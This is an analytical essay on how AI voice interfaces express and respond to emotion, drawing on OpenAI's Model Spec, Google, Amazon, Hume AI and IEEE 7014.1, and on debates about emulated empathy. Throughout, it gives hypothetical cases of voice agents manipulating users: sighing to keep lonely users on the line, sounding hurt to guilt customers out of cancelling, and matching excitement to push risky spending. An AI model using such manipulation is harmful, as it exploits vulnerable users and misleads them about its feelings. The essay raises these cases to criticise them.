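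**Distress and anger.** A synthetic voice may sound furious or frightened if someone asks it to. OpenAI forbids gratuitous abuse by default but lets users request it, as in its example of a balding professor who asks the model to "roast" him. The rule concerns insults, so it doesn't clearly cover polite words spoken in an angry voice. A debt collector's voice agent could say "We still haven't received your payment" in a tone of barely controlled rage, and a listener would recognise the hostility at once. The best objection under OpenAI's rules would be that the anger didn't suit the context, but the operator could answer that it had asked for a firm voice.

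A voice that trembles while discussing a user's bereavement implies that the speaker is grieving too. OpenAI rejects replies in which the model pretends in words to have feelings. Whether a tremble is the same kind of pretence is a question for the rules on honesty, but the instruction to speak as if human gives the model no reason to avoid trembling.

Laughter and sighs convey meaning without words, so rules about wording don't cover them. OpenAI's instruction to be emotive would allow a laugh where a person might laugh. Its sample prompt for GPT-Live goes further and instructs the model to give a small laugh after most of the user's completed thoughts. A model that followed that instruction mechanically would laugh when a user disclosed a diagnosis. The guideline on context is supposed to prevent this, but an operator's explicit instruction outranks a guideline, so the operator has to anticipate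 the problem and write an exception.

Goodbyes also test what emotions a voice may express. OpenAI tells the model to respond in kind when a user signs off, and to ask questions for the user's benefit, not just to keep the conversation going. If the companion in the earlier example says "Oh. Okay, good night," the words follow both instructions, but if the voice sighs first, the user may well stay on the line.

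**Sensitive topics.** OpenAI asks the model to acknowledge the feelings of users who discuss their mental health, to avoid false reassurance, and not to pretend to know what they are going through. It also tells the model never to change the subject or quit the conversation. But the automatic checks around GPT-Live can interrupt with a spoken message and, in what OpenAI calls higher-risk cases, end the call. There may be good reasons to interrupt, but a message that sounds recorded could feel dismissive to someone who is confiding something personal, and the system card gives no standard for how the message should sound.

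### What became of the 2024 warning

In its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI warned that a humanlike voice could encourage anthropomorphism (attributing human qualities to a machine) and emotional reliance (depending on an AI system for emotional support to a degree that harms the user's life or relationships). AllSides (2024) reported that someone told the model during testing, "This is our last day together," and that OpenAI saw users form an emotional relationship with the software that they seemed sad to give up. Tom's Guide reported that the voice had also produced erotic and violent speech in tests, although OpenAI judged the model safe to release.

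Later documents addressed the part of the warning about relationships. When OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025, it published a new evaluation of whether the model's answers broke its policies on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. Another language model graded the answers. At the end of that month, the company added the root-level rule on human relationships to the Model Spec, describing the addition as discouraging behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. This was a substantial response because operators cannot switch the rule off.

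OpenAI moved in the opposite direction on how the voice sounds, treating human likeness as a source of risk in 2024 but as a selling point by 2025. In the February 2025 edition of its Model Spec, it summarised the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". In June it upgraded ChatGPT's voice for paying users and promoted in its release notes subtler intonation, realistic pauses and better expression of emotions such as empathy and sarcasm. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) offers operators voice products that "feel more natural".

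The two positions are compatible if reliance comes mainly from what a model says about the relationship. Tests of GPT-Live offer a little evidence on whether OpenAI is controlling the problem. OpenAI compared the new models with those used in its previous voice mode, on one set of difficult prompts from real users and another of artificial prompts. Higher scores are better.

| Emotional reliance score | Previous model | GPT-Live model |
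|---|---|---|
| Larger model, real users' prompts | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Larger model, artificial prompts | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Smaller model, real users' prompts | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Smaller model, artificial prompts | 0.72 | 0.89 |

The models improved greatly on the artificial prompts, which OpenAI generated from its own safety policies. On real users' prompts, however, the larger model's score fell, though only in emotional reliance, one of six categories. The fall was not statistically significant and may be due to chance, but OpenAI had built the test around cases that the previous models handled imperfectly, which should have favoured the new ones. OpenAI also points out that real conversations are more ambiguous and often have longer histories, and emotional reliance tends to develop in such conversations.

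None of these scores isolates the effect of the voice. The old and new models also differed in timing, training and much else, and OpenAI's system card reports no comparison between a plain and an expressive delivery of the same reply. OpenAI had named the humanlike voice as a risk two years earlier, but its card for this more humanlike voice did not include a test of that risk.

### Whether the default voice should be plain

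One precaution in response to the 2024 warning is to make the voice plain, meaning clear and polite with little variation in emotion, unless the user asks for something else. The opposing view is that a flat voice is itself inappropriate in a painful conversation, and that someone who has just described a death should not have to change a setting to hear a gentler voice.

A plain default voice would protect people who never choose one. Someone who knows that an expressive assistant is a machine may still find its company easier than other people's, and the users most likely to grow attached are probably the least likely to ask for a duller voice. A plain default would protect them even if they don't notice their own habits. It would also prevent operators from using a wounded tone to make customers feel guilty for cancelling.

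A plain voice is also easier to check. Listeners could probably agree that a supposedly neutral voice had giggled, but they would find it harder to agree on whether a giggle suited the context, as OpenAI's present rule requires. Expressive systems also make mistakes. When OpenAI made ChatGPT's voice more expressive in June 2025, it warned of unexpected variations in tone and pitch, and of rare unintended sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music. A sudden rise in pitch does little harm when the voice is reading a recipe, but it could sound like amusement in a conversation about a miscarriage.

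The trouble with a flat voice is that listeners still hear emotion in it. When people share bad news, they expect the other speaker's voice to change, and they notice when it doesn't. OpenAI gives the example of a user who is still grieving for a father a year after his death and worries that friends are tired of hearing about it. The company rejects a brisk reply because it ignores the user's emotional state. The approved reply offers sympathy and suggests a support group, a therapist or a journal. If a voice read that reply flatly, the user might reasonably conclude that the machine was tired of hearing about it too.

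It is also unclear how much of the reliance comes from the voice. In the passage that AllSides quotes from the 2024 report, OpenAI traced the potential for over-reliance to the model's ability to complete tasks and remember key details about the user, which a model with a plain voice can also do. The GPT-5 evaluation also treats dependence as a problem for ChatGPT in general, not only its voice mode. If memory and constant availability cause most of the attachment, a plain default voice would take comfort away from grieving users without removing the main cause.

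The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much expressive delivery adds to reliance when the words, memory and availability stay the same, and nobody has established this in these documents. A developer could find out by randomly assigning users to plain or expressive versions of the same assistant and following them for several months. OpenAI has the users and the models to do this. Until someone does, developers have to choose a default without knowing the effect, and the more cautious choice isn't obvious because both options can hurt people.

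Part of the dispute disappears if a plain voice doesn't have to be flat. A good nurse who gives bad news speaks quietly and slowly but doesn't sob. OpenAI's starter template for GPT-Live comes close to this with a warm, unhurried voice that is "not overly cheerful". Such a voice would answer the objection about coldness. It would also exclude sighs, trembling and hurt pauses, the displays that most suggest a person with needs of their own. Defenders of a plain voice have the better argument about those displays, since a grieving user can receive kindness without them, but their case against any softening at all is weaker.

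A developer could write such a default as a short rule telling the voice to speak gently about painful subjects and not to sigh, cry, flirt or sound hurt unless the user has asked for a performance. Listeners could check from a recording whether the voice followed most of the rule. Reserving the choice for the user is harder because, under OpenAI's levels of authority, operators can override every default that users can. A companionship app could therefore switch the hurt voice back on. To prevent that, OpenAI would have to put the rule at system level, where operators can't override it, and include in it the user's right to ask for a performance.

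## When a voice may respond to or copy the user's emotion

A gentle default voice determines how an assistant sounds when a call begins, but not how it should respond if the caller starts to shout. It can ignore the emotion, copy it, answer in a calmer tone, or ask the user what is going on. Asking is done mainly through words, so the assistant can combine it with any of the other responses.

Hume AI's EVI mixes these policies, matching excitement and calmness but offsetting frustration and sadness. This probably suits most calls, but it works badly for one of the three hypothetical users below.

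### Three difficult calls

| | Angry caller, charged twice | Panicking user with a tight chest | Elated user about to spend her savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | A sunny voice seems to mock her | A steady pace helps, but brightness jars | The voice adds no excitement but may miss the danger |
| Copy | The call becomes a quarrel | The voice confirms his fear | The voice endorses the plan |
| Soften | She has room to explain | He can follow instructions | She may pause, or may hear disapproval |
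| Ask | Useful if the question is about the bill | Essential, since this may be an emergency | Likely to bring out how little she has slept |

The angry caller is ringing her broadband company for the third time. If the voice copies her, it says "I can see two payments on your account" loudly and sharply, and she will hear a provocation even though the words look helpful in a transcript. A lower, slower delivery is better. Asking about her anger can backfire, because "You sound angry" invites her to reply that of course she is.

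Suppose a panicking man is breathing fast and can't get enough air. A voice that copied him would speak too quickly for him to follow, and would suggest that there was reason to be afraid. Slow, short sentences are better, but relying on a gentle delivery alone is dangerous because he may be having a panic attack or a heart attack, and his tone can't show which. The voice has to ask about pain and whether anyone is with him, and tell him to call an ambulance if there is any doubt. It can do this calmly without implying that he is safe.

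The third user has slept for three hours in two days. Talking fast and laughing, she says she is putting her savings into a friend's restaurant tonight. A system that matches pleasant emotions will sound thrilled too. Its words might be prudent ("That's a big step, so check the contract first"), but a thrilled delivery turns the warning into encouragement, and she may be in a manic episode. A level, friendly voice avoids this, even if it is level only because the system ignores emotion. It would help more to ask how she has been sleeping and whether the payment could wait until she has talked to someone she trusts. The system can ask both questions without diagnosing her, which matters because a woman who has just become a grandmother might sound exactly the same.

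### Why an exact copy can't calm anyone

A simple example shows the problem with copying a caller's emotion. The emotion's intensity is measured from 0 to 10 and starts at 7, and each reply is assumed to move the caller halfway towards the intensity of the voice. If the caller is at *u* and the voice at *v*, the caller's next level is (*u* + *v*) / 2.

| Voice | After one reply | After two | After three |
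|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the caller exactly | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Copies, but one point too high | 7.5 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Speaks at half the caller's intensity | 5.3 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Stays at 2 whatever the caller does | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

A voice that copies the caller's emotion exactly gives the caller no different emotional state to move towards. If the voice expresses the emotion more strongly than the caller does, perhaps because the system misjudged the caller, it makes things steadily worse.

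The last row is awkward for companies that sell empathic voices, since the voice that never adapts does best. Adaptation is worth having only if the assumption fails, for instance because callers resent a calm voice that doesn't seem to have noticed their distress. That is plausible, because a frightened person may hear perfect composure as indifference. The best case for a little copying is therefore that a voice could start closer to the caller's energy, to show that it had registered the problem, and slow down over the next few replies. A developer who wanted to do this would need evidence that callers calm down as the voice does.

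### What Google and Amazon offer

Google's *Live API capabilities guide* shows operators how to turn on affective dialog, which adapts Gemini's response style to the user's expression and tone. The operator sets a single value to true. Google documents no other setting for choosing between copying the user's emotion and calming the user, or for exempting an emotion such as anger.

Google's descriptions of the feature don't settle whether the voice will copy the user's emotion or respond to it. In a table in an earlier edition of the guide, Google described the model as adapting its style "to match the expression and tone of the input", which sounds like copying. Google Cloud promises that the model will respond "appropriately" to emotional expressions. In August 2025, Google's *Gemini Live* gave an example of softening in the consumer assistant, which might answer in a calmer, more measured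 voice if a user talked about a stressful topic. That example depends on the topic, so the user's words alone could trigger the change.

It is also unclear which models adapt. The earlier edition of the guide listed affective dialog as unsupported on Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, yet Wu and Ding promoted the same model as better at adjusting to frustration and confusion. Apparently a model can adapt without the setting, or at least Google believes it can. In September 2026 Google launched a successor, Gemini 3.8 Live, which Ouyang and Jaganathan (2026) describe in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* as built for natural conversation. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* tells operators that the instructions for affective dialog don't apply to this model. It says that another feature, which lets the model stay silent when a remark doesn't call for a reply, is included.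 It doesn't say this about affective dialog, so operators can't tell whether Gemini 3.8 Live always adapts to emotion or has lost the feature.

With the older 2.5 model, an operator can check the behaviour by playing the same angry recording with the setting on and then off, and comparing the replies. Without that setting, the operator has to vary the tone of the recording instead.

Amazon's wording is similarly open. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova Sonic, a new speech-to-speech model* (2025) describes a model that can adapt its intonation, prosody and style to "align with" the speech it receives. Rohit Prasad, then head of Amazon's artificial general intelligence work, gave a clear example of copying in GeekWire's *Amazon enters real-time AI voice race with Nova Sonic*. "If you're excited about Hawaii, it will be excited about it," he said, and if not, it would suggest somewhere else. A voice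 that shares the excitement is pleasant for a holidaymaker with money to spare, but a travel company's version could also help sell a holiday to someone in the same state as the woman with the restaurant.

The original Nova Sonic reached end of life in September 2026, according to AWS's *Nova Sonic*. Constellation Research's *Time To Get Loud With Voice-Driven Experience* describes its successor as trained to "respond in kind" to emotion and tone. Taken literally, that means copying the user's emotion, but the phrase comes from an analyst firm and may be imprecise. AWS's recommended baseline prompt for voice asks for a "warm, professional, and helpful" assistant, which gives every caller the same starting tone.

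### Hume AI limits the reading, not the reply

Hume AI gives operators four scientific best practices, which are much more careful but all concern how to read the user.

No one should assume a one-to-one mapping between what people feel and what they express. A high score for "anger" means only that the voice resembles voices people tend to call angry, so an operator who writes "the customer is angry" in a call record is claiming more than the score shows.

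Operators should also consider emotions other than the highest-scoring one. Suppose a caller's recording scores 0.41 for anger, 0.39 for fear and 0.30 for pain. A program that keeps only the highest score will treat the caller as angry and apologise, even though the fear and pain scores are a reason to ask whether the caller is hurt. Hume AI supports this advice with 2019 research by Cowen and colleagues. They found that two popular models of emotion, one with six basic categories and one with scales for pleasantness and arousal, each captured at most 30 per cent of the variance in the emotions that people reliably report and recognise.

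The remaining practices deal with setting and culture. Anger on a football field sounds different from anger on a customer service call, so operators should find out from their own data which signals matter. Because cultures differ in what expressions mean and how often and how strongly people show them, operators should test an application in each population that will use it and adjust the model where necessary. An outsider could ask an operator for these test results, since without them a user in Lagos cannot know whether anyone tested the system on Nigerian speakers.

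None of these practices limits mimicry. A system must at least treat an angry caller's voice as unpleasant or intense to soften its reply, but it can copy the caller's loudness and pace without any label or theory of what the caller feels. An operator could therefore follow all of Hume AI's scientific advice and still release a voice that shouts back at angry callers.

The product descriptions above from Google and Amazon don't forbid mimicry either. OpenAI's rules still allow a preset voice to copy a user's panic, and the guideline on shifts in tone calls for a response without specifying which one. The Hume Initiative's principle of emotional primacy would rule out copying a user's excitement to sell something, because of the sales purpose rather than the excited voice.

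A developer could easily write a rule that forbids the voice from ever copying anger, fear or distress, and from copying excitement while the user is making a decision about money, health or safety. Anyone with a recording of both sides of the call could check whether the voice followed the first part. Checking the second part would also require judging what the user was deciding, but the transcript would usually show that.

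### How systems misread voices

Softening and asking depend on reading the user correctly. *Ethical Awareness in Paralinguistics* (Batliner, Neumann and colleagues, 2022) explains several ways that reading fails. In the paper, paralinguistics covers tone, laughter, screams and the connotations of words. The paper predates most of today's speech-to-speech models, so current systems may make fewer mistakes, but the causes remain.

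Batliner and colleagues say developers have too often trained emotion recognisers on acted speech, or on samples from a single culture, language or age group. An actor told to sound afraid produces clear, strong fear, but someone ringing about a biopsy result may sound polite and tired, and speak slightly too quickly. Researchers still disagree about whether everyday emotions are usually clear and strong or weak and mixed. Users also act when they use sarcasm, tell stories in other people's voices or rehearse difficult conversations, and a caller who learns that anger brings an apology and a discount has a reason to act angry.

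Noise can cause a less obvious error, in which a recogniser learns the properties of the microphone or the room instead of the emotion. If most of the angry recordings in its training data came from mobile phones in the street, it may classify anyone who calls from a bus stop as angry. The overall score wouldn't reveal this, particularly if the test recordings came from the same places as the training recordings.

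Some people's ordinary voices also differ from the pattern a system expects. Some autistic people speak with little variation in pitch even when they are delighted. Parkinson's disease can make a voice quiet and flat, and asthma can make a relaxed person sound short of breath. A system could misread these voices less often by comparing each user's speech with how that person usually sounds, and Batliner and colleagues note that a personalised system is more precise than a general one. To do this, a company must keep some record of each user's usual voice.

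Plain accuracy can mislead when some emotions are much more common than others in the test recordings. If 90 of 100 recordings are neutral and 10 are angry, a system that always answers "neutral" is right 90 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore often use unweighted average recall, which is the share of recordings in each class that the system recognises correctly, averaged over the classes. The same system scores only 50 per cent on this measure. The meaning of a score also depends on the number of classes. Random guessing scores 50 per cent with two classes and 12.5 per cent with eight, so a score of 60 per cent is poor for separating angry from neutral speech but far above chance for eight emotions.

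Batliner and colleagues say that performance often falls on new data and that published claims are closer to promises than to proven facts. They suggest that performance of 70 per cent can be acceptable for an assessment if human experts do no better, whereas a yes-or-no decision in court would require 100 per cent. They set a higher standard for systems that react during the conversation, but consider simple emotional backchannels, the spoken equivalent of a nod, harmless. Google Cloud's configuration instructions for affective dialog give no error rate, so an operator who wants one has to measure it.

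When an emotion is rare, even a fairly good detector's flags will often be wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 callers are panicking, and that the system detects 40 of them but also flags 10 per cent of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 callers it flags, or about 30 per cent, are panicking. The other 95 may have a cold, a bad line or a naturally rapid voice.

The policy determines how the error affects those 95 callers. If the voice softens, they hear slightly slow speech. If it asks, they answer one unnecessary question. If it becomes frantic to match their supposed panic, they will wonder what has gone wrong. The ten panicking callers whom the detector missed hear the default voice, which is another reason to make the default gentle.

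Asking also lets the user correct the mistake. A voice could say, "You sound out of breath. Are you all right?" and the user could answer that she has just climbed the stairs. She also learns from the question that the system has been analysing her voice, which she might otherwise never know. Batliner and colleagues treat telling users what the system has detected as relevant to transparency. They call this "mirroring", but they don't mean mimicry. Several such questions in one call would be tiresome, so the voice should ask only when the answer would change what it does next.

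### Testing whether matching helps

People may like and trust a voice more if it matches their own. Testing this would require keeping the words of each reply the same, randomly assigning callers to a copying, softening or steady voice, and letting each conversation run for several turns. Amazon's published listening test of Nova Sonic can't answer the question because its raters compared single exchanges, so they couldn't hear an argument build up, and they weren't the people whose emotions the model was responding to.

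The experimenter should measure mood and trust separately. In the restaurant case, the thrilled voice might well score highest on both, since the user is enjoying herself and feels understood. Her trust would be useful if the voice led her to take good advice, but harmful if she felt encouraged to send the money. A better test would put deliberate mistakes in some replies and check whether people noticed fewer of them when the voice matched their mood. If they did, matching had made them less careful, however much they liked it.

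The results should also be broken down by the caller's emotion. If most calls are cheerful, copying the caller's emotion could look better on average even if it ruined a few angry calls.

### Is adaptation manipulation by design?

A critic can object to softening the voice as well as to copying the user's emotion. The system detects an emotion and changes its delivery to change how the user feels or acts. The user didn't ask for this and usually doesn't notice it. On this view, a good motive makes the practice kinder, but it is still manipulation.

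People constantly adjust their voices to other people's emotions, and this is the usual defense of voice interfaces that do the same. A nurse slows down for a frightened patient, and a friend lowers his voice when the conversation turns to a death. Nobody calls that manipulation, and we would think less of a nurse who refused to do it. The comparison is fair only up to a point, because a company can test twenty tones of voice on a million customers and keep the one that produces the most sales. A nurse can't do that, and a patient has a much better chance of working out what a nurse wants than a customer has with a company.

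One way to tell acceptable changes in the voice from unacceptable ones is to ask whether they would still work if the voice explained them. Slow speech still works if the voice says, "I'm speaking slowly because you sound frightened." An excited tone would lose its effect if the voice said, "I'm sounding excited because excited customers book more holidays." The test isn't perfect, since even sincere comfort can lose something when the speaker explains the technique, but it seems to give the right answer in both of these cases.

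Defenders of adaptation also argue that a voice that can't respond to emotion is less safe in a crisis. Suppose a user says in a shaking voice, "I'm fine, I just need to know how many of these tablets I can take." In a transcript this is an ordinary question about a dose. The signs of danger are mostly in the tone, and a system that discards tone may simply answer with a number. This is a strong argument for letting a system detect emotion and ask whether the user is safe before discussing doses. It doesn't support copying the user's emotion, because replying in a shaking voice wouldn't help.

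It also makes an off switch harder to design. Users who dislike a voice that reacts to their mood should be able to turn the reactions off. They could still ask directly for slower or faster speech, which Google has promised for Gemini Live. But the Hume Initiative's consent principle suggests that users should also be able to stop the system from analysing their tone, and then it would miss the shaking voice. A developer could offer one switch for the voice's reactions and another for tone analysis, and explain before anyone uses the second that it also turns off a safety check.

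## Honesty about simulated feeling

A voice interface can respond well to a caller's distress and still give a false impression of what it feels. OpenAI's Model Spec doesn't settle whether a voice that trembles when a caller mentions a bereavement is pretending to grieve. Two IEEE documents address the question more directly because they are entirely about emulated empathy.

### The two IEEE documents

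The older document, IEEE 7014-2024, is a general standard for systems that try to emulate aspects of human empathy. IEEE authorised the project in June 2019 and published the standard five years later (IEEE, 2024). The working group's IEEE page describes its subject as systems that can "identify, quantify, respond to, or simulate affective states".

That scope is wider than the Hume Initiative's. It covers a synthesiser that always sounds cheerful, because it simulates an emotion, and a model that became sensitive to tone by accident, because it can respond to emotion.

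IEEE (2026) describes IEEE 7014.1-2026 as an extension of IEEE 7014 to general-purpose AI that companies market as companions, assistants, agents or similar partners. IEEE's board approved the extension in February 2026, and IEEE published it in June. ChatGPT Voice fits the description, but a program that only scores a caller's tone falls under IEEE 7014 alone.

The titles of the two documents also indicate how binding each one is. In IEEE's drafting conventions, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to conform, "should" marks a recommendation, and "may" marks a permitted option. A standard can set requirements, whereas a recommended practice such as 7014.1 mainly gives advice. Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* summarises its 29 recommendations in phrases such as "Don't exploit emotion", which sound like prohibitions. A company that ignored one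 would depart from what IEEE considers good practice without breaking a requirement.

The lab's summary lists the issues that the recommendations address. The table pairs those that matter most for voice with invented examples.

| Issue in 7014.1 | A voice that would raise it |
|---|---|
| Telling people they are talking to a machine | A caller asks whether she has reached a person, and the voice laughs the question off |
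| Imitation of real or living people | A man hears medicine reminders in his daughter's voice and thinks she recorded them |
| Manipulation | A charity's voice agent sounds crushed when a donor says no |
| Sycophancy | A voice gasps with delight at a poor business plan |
| Emotional dependency | A companion sounds relieved whenever the user cancels plans with friends |
| Children | A toy whimpers when a child puts it away |
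| Crisis situations | A soothing voice keeps a suicidal caller talking and never mentions human help |
| "Ghostbots" that imitate the dead | A dead husband's cloned voice breaks on the words "I miss you" |

According to Emotional AI Lab, AI performs care without feeling it, and "design and regulation should never blur the two". OpenAI's instruction that replies should sound as if a human spoke them is in tension with this advice. A developer could try to follow both by making the voice humanlike and telling users that it's a machine, but that works only if knowing this counteracts the impression the voice gives.

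### Weak and strong empathy

Andrew McStay, a professor at Bangor University, chaired the 7014.1 working group, which had about 70 members. The group distinguishes weak from strong empathy. Weak empathy means reading and judging people's states and behaviour, and interacting with them on that basis. Strong empathy adds to this fellow-feeling, solidarity, being present with the other person and taking responsibility towards them.

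In an interview with IEEE during the drafting, McStay gave the example of someone lost in a building just before a meeting. A passer-by who has felt the same mild panic recognises it and offers to help. A machine might detect the signs and give good directions, but it hasn't felt the panic itself. McStay doesn't object to the directions, but he does object to people mistaking weak empathy for strong, and to a machine that pretends to care in order to collect personal information. IEEE's *Ethics and Empathy-Based Human-AI Partnering* reports that participants in two Tokyo workshops in June 2024 also wanted AI partners to keep the two kinds of empathy distinct.

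Responsibility matters as much as feeling in a voice interface, though it gets less attention. A friend who says "I'm here for you" takes on an obligation and can be ashamed of failing to meet it. An app takes on no such obligation when it says the same words, however tenderly, and its owner could shut the service down the next day.

*Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad?* (Bakir and McStay, 2024) treats emulated empathy and weak empathy as the same thing in its summary, but later defines emulated empathy as the use of AI to display the appearance of strong empathy. The later definition is better for writing rules about voices. A voice that slows down for a panicking caller uses weak empathy without pretending to share the panic, while a voice that catches on "I'm so sorry" gives the appearance of strong empathy. If both count as emulated empathy, the term can't separate the useful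 practice from the doubtful one.

### When deception might be acceptable

Bakir and McStay conclude that deception in emulated empathy is sometimes acceptable. They were giving their own views, and IEEE printed a notice in the paper stating that the paper isn't an IEEE standard. If they accept a practice, that doesn't mean 7014.1 permits it.

One definition of deception is misleading others into believing something that the deceiver doesn't believe. When a machine misleads people, it's unclear whether anyone has to intend this for it to count as deception. Sorell and Draper require an intention to create false beliefs, perhaps on the developer's part. Sharkey and Sharkey hold that a robot deceives people if its behaviour leads them to think it cares about them, whatever its makers intended.

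The disagreement matters for speech-to-speech models, which can pick up behaviors that nobody chose. A model might learn from recorded conversations to sigh before it gives bad news. On Sorell and Draper's view, the developer hasn't deceived anyone when the first sigh occurs, while on Sharkey and Sharkey's view the deception has already begun. But once the developer's testers have heard the sigh and it releases the voice anyway, it has chosen to keep the sigh and can no longer rely on Sorell and Draper's view.

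Bakir and McStay borrow two categories from the philosopher John Danaher. In superficial state deception, a machine signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks, as when its voice sounds grief-stricken. In hidden state deception, it conceals one that it has. This includes a robot that turns its head away, as if it couldn't see, while its sensors keep recording. A voice assistant would do the same if it chatted casually while software scored the caller's fear. A developer could remove every sigh and tremble from the voice and still deceive callers in this second way.

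The white paper accepts superficial deception in entertainment, when people know what they're hearing, as in an audio drama. It also accepts deception that helps a person and a machine interact, provided that it serves the user. The paper's example is the "uh-huh" of Apple's Siri, which many people answer with "thanks" although they know that Siri has no feelings. Bakir and McStay see no necessary harm in this, particularly if users consent. They don't accept it when a company uses the empathy to hide other motives or goes to great lengths to suggest that the relationship is mutual.

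Siri's "uh-huh" is easy to defend, though, because it mainly signals that the system has received what the user said, which is usually true. A catch in the voice signals that the speaker is upset. Someone could accept "uh-huh" and "mhmm" and still object to the catch, so the example does little to justify sounds that express grief or affection.

Bakir and McStay also give reasons to reject this kind of deception. It can distort people's decisions, teach them to trust machines with tasks they can't handle, and take away what makes companionship valuable. They also review Mlonyeni's 2024 argument that an AI which learns a user's emotional attitudes creates an "emotional bubble", in which the user believes someone else shares their attitude but is only hearing it reflected back. This argument applies directly to emotional mimicry. A man who is furious with his sister and hears the same fury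 in his companion's voice may think that a second person has judged her and agrees with him. Matching could mislead users about how much support they have even if it never made anyone angrier.

For Bakir and McStay, the seriousness of a deception depends on whether it causes harm, whether it is obvious, whether anyone has explained it adequately, and whether it brings pleasure or makes the system easier to use. Pleasure and ease of use can't excuse interference with a person's freedom to decide. People expect loyalty from a friend but not from a shop assistant, so a company that sells a voice as a friend has to meet a higher standard than one that sells a booking line, even if both use the same model.

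The paper ends by recommending that a system give accurate information about itself, reveal its identity when asked, and avoid feigning mental states or reporting experiences in the first person. It also recommends safeguards on humanlike cues, partly because lonely people seem more inclined to attribute human qualities to machines.

These recommendations fit awkwardly with the paper's earlier argument, because a ban on feigned mental states would exclude most of the superficial deception that the paper has just accepted. Bakir and McStay say that honesty may be balanced against a better user experience, and they propose testing whether the deception has real-world consequences and whether there is any risk of confusion about what the partner is. "Any risk" is a very strict standard that few expressive voices with a large audience would meet. The working group knew that this was hard, and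 in *When is Deception OK?*, Bakir, Bennet and colleagues (2024) count it among the questions that "do not have easy answers".

### One disclosure and many sighs

Most of this argument applies to text as well as speech, but speech makes disclosure harder. Suppose a caller is told once that the speaker is a machine, and the voice then sighs or catches in one out of every five replies. In a 20-minute call with 60 replies, the caller would hear 12 signs that the machine has feelings after that single disclosure.

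The caller can remember the statement "I'm an AI" and think about it, but the sigh can affect her without changing any belief she would state if asked. Bakir and McStay note that people mostly perceive humanlike qualities involuntarily, so someone who understands what a chatbot is may still not treat it like other media.

Repeating the disclosure would help only a little. A reminder after every sigh would be absurd, and a grieving caller would probably find it cruel. The tone of the disclosure can also contradict its words. A companion could say "I'm only an AI, I don't have feelings" so wistfully that the user felt sorry for it, even though the disclosure would look exemplary in a transcript.

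It's easier to leave out the sounds that cause the problem, but that requires deciding which sounds they are. Listeners don't treat every kind tone as evidence of feeling. When a recorded announcement at a railway station apologises for a delay, passengers take the apology as a courtesy. People also speak slowly and quietly to the bereaved as a courtesy, whatever they feel themselves. A tremble or a catch in the voice is different because people usually can't help it. Listeners therefore believe it, and designing a machine to produce one exploits that belief.

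So a tremble in the voice is the same kind of pretence as a false claim to be sad, and may be more persuasive. Honesty is another reason to allow such sounds only in performances the user has asked for. The voice could still use any delivery that people adopt out of courtesy. Laughter is harder to classify, because people laugh out of politeness as well as amusement. The small laugh in OpenAI's sample prompt would probably pass as politeness, but helpless giggling at a user's joke would not.

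The rule doesn't depend on proving that machines feel nothing. A developer can add or remove a catch in the voice with an instruction, so the sound isn't evidence of an inner state, even if there is one. Emotional AI Lab says flatly that AI doesn't feel care, which some people will think is too confident.

Simulated feeling can raise concerns even when the user asks for it. A widow who hears her dead husband's voice break on "I miss you" knows that a machine is speaking, and she may have requested it. She resembles the knowing audience that Bakir and McStay accept, except that an audience leaves when the play ends, and she may call again every night. Her husband might have agreed to the use of his voice but not to expressing a longing that someone else scripted. The lab's summary lists both grief and consent under this heading. A cautious developer would get separate permission for using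 the voice and for scripting its expressions of longing, and would keep the cloned voice from pleading with her to stay.

Children are another difficult group. The white paper quotes the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who asks whether a machine seems "alive enough" for a child to have a relationship with it, rather than whether the child believes it's alive. A six-year-old could answer correctly that a toy is a machine and still feel obliged to comfort it when it whimpers. The problem extends to teenagers. *Do AI Companions Understand? Most UK Teens Say Yes* is a 2026 report by McStay and Bakir for Emotional AI Lab. Believing that an AI understands is different from believing that it feels, but a notice with only the words "this is an AI" contradicts neither belief.

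Bakir and McStay nonetheless don't want to ban all such play. Children have always talked to dolls, and they have a right to take part in digital life as well as to be safe in it. The paper therefore urges caution in general and prohibition in some circumstances. On this approach, a toy that giggles when tickled seems harmless, but one that whimpers at bedtime gives the child a duty to something that can't suffer from neglect, and probably also makes the child play for longer.

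### The case for simulated empathy

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) takes a very different approach, setting aside what the machine feels and considering what it does for the listener. Its four authors had previously disagreed about whether empathy was good at all, but they agreed that expressions of empathy can leave people feeling heard and cared for. They argued that people might be better off if AI can supply more of these expressions.

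Their evidence came from text. In one study, health professionals compared ChatGPT's answers to medical questions on Reddit with those of verified physicians and preferred ChatGPT's bedside manner. In another, people who confided in a chatbot felt as good afterwards as people who confided in a person. Other research found that people often disclose more to virtual agents because they worry less about being judged. The authors also tried ChatGPT themselves and reported that its expressions of empathy didn't decline over time as a tired person's would, and that it didn't favour one group over another.

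This supports a fairly limited conclusion because the health professionals were bystanders, and a patient might have reacted differently to the same answer. Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge this and want researchers to study the people who receive the empathy. Their trials with ChatGPT are suggestive at best. The study of confiding is the most relevant because it measured how the people confiding felt, but it doesn't show that an emotional voice would add anything.

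They call it "dishonest and manipulative" to deploy empathic AI without transparency, and they think it is unethical for a technology to depend on people's naivety. They compare empathic AI to fiction, where viewers can care about a television character without believing that the character exists. They and the IEEE group agree on disclosure but differ over how much is left to worry about once the user knows the empathy is simulated.

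Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, whom Bakir and McStay cite, make an older objection that simulated empathy is the opposite of empathy. They think it sets off social responses in the listener's brain that only another living being should trigger. That seems too strong if it applies to all comfort from machines, because novels and films set off the same responses and few people think that's wrong. The objection is more persuasive about an AI companion, which, unlike a novel, answers back, learns what moves a particular user, and has an owner who profits from another hour of use.

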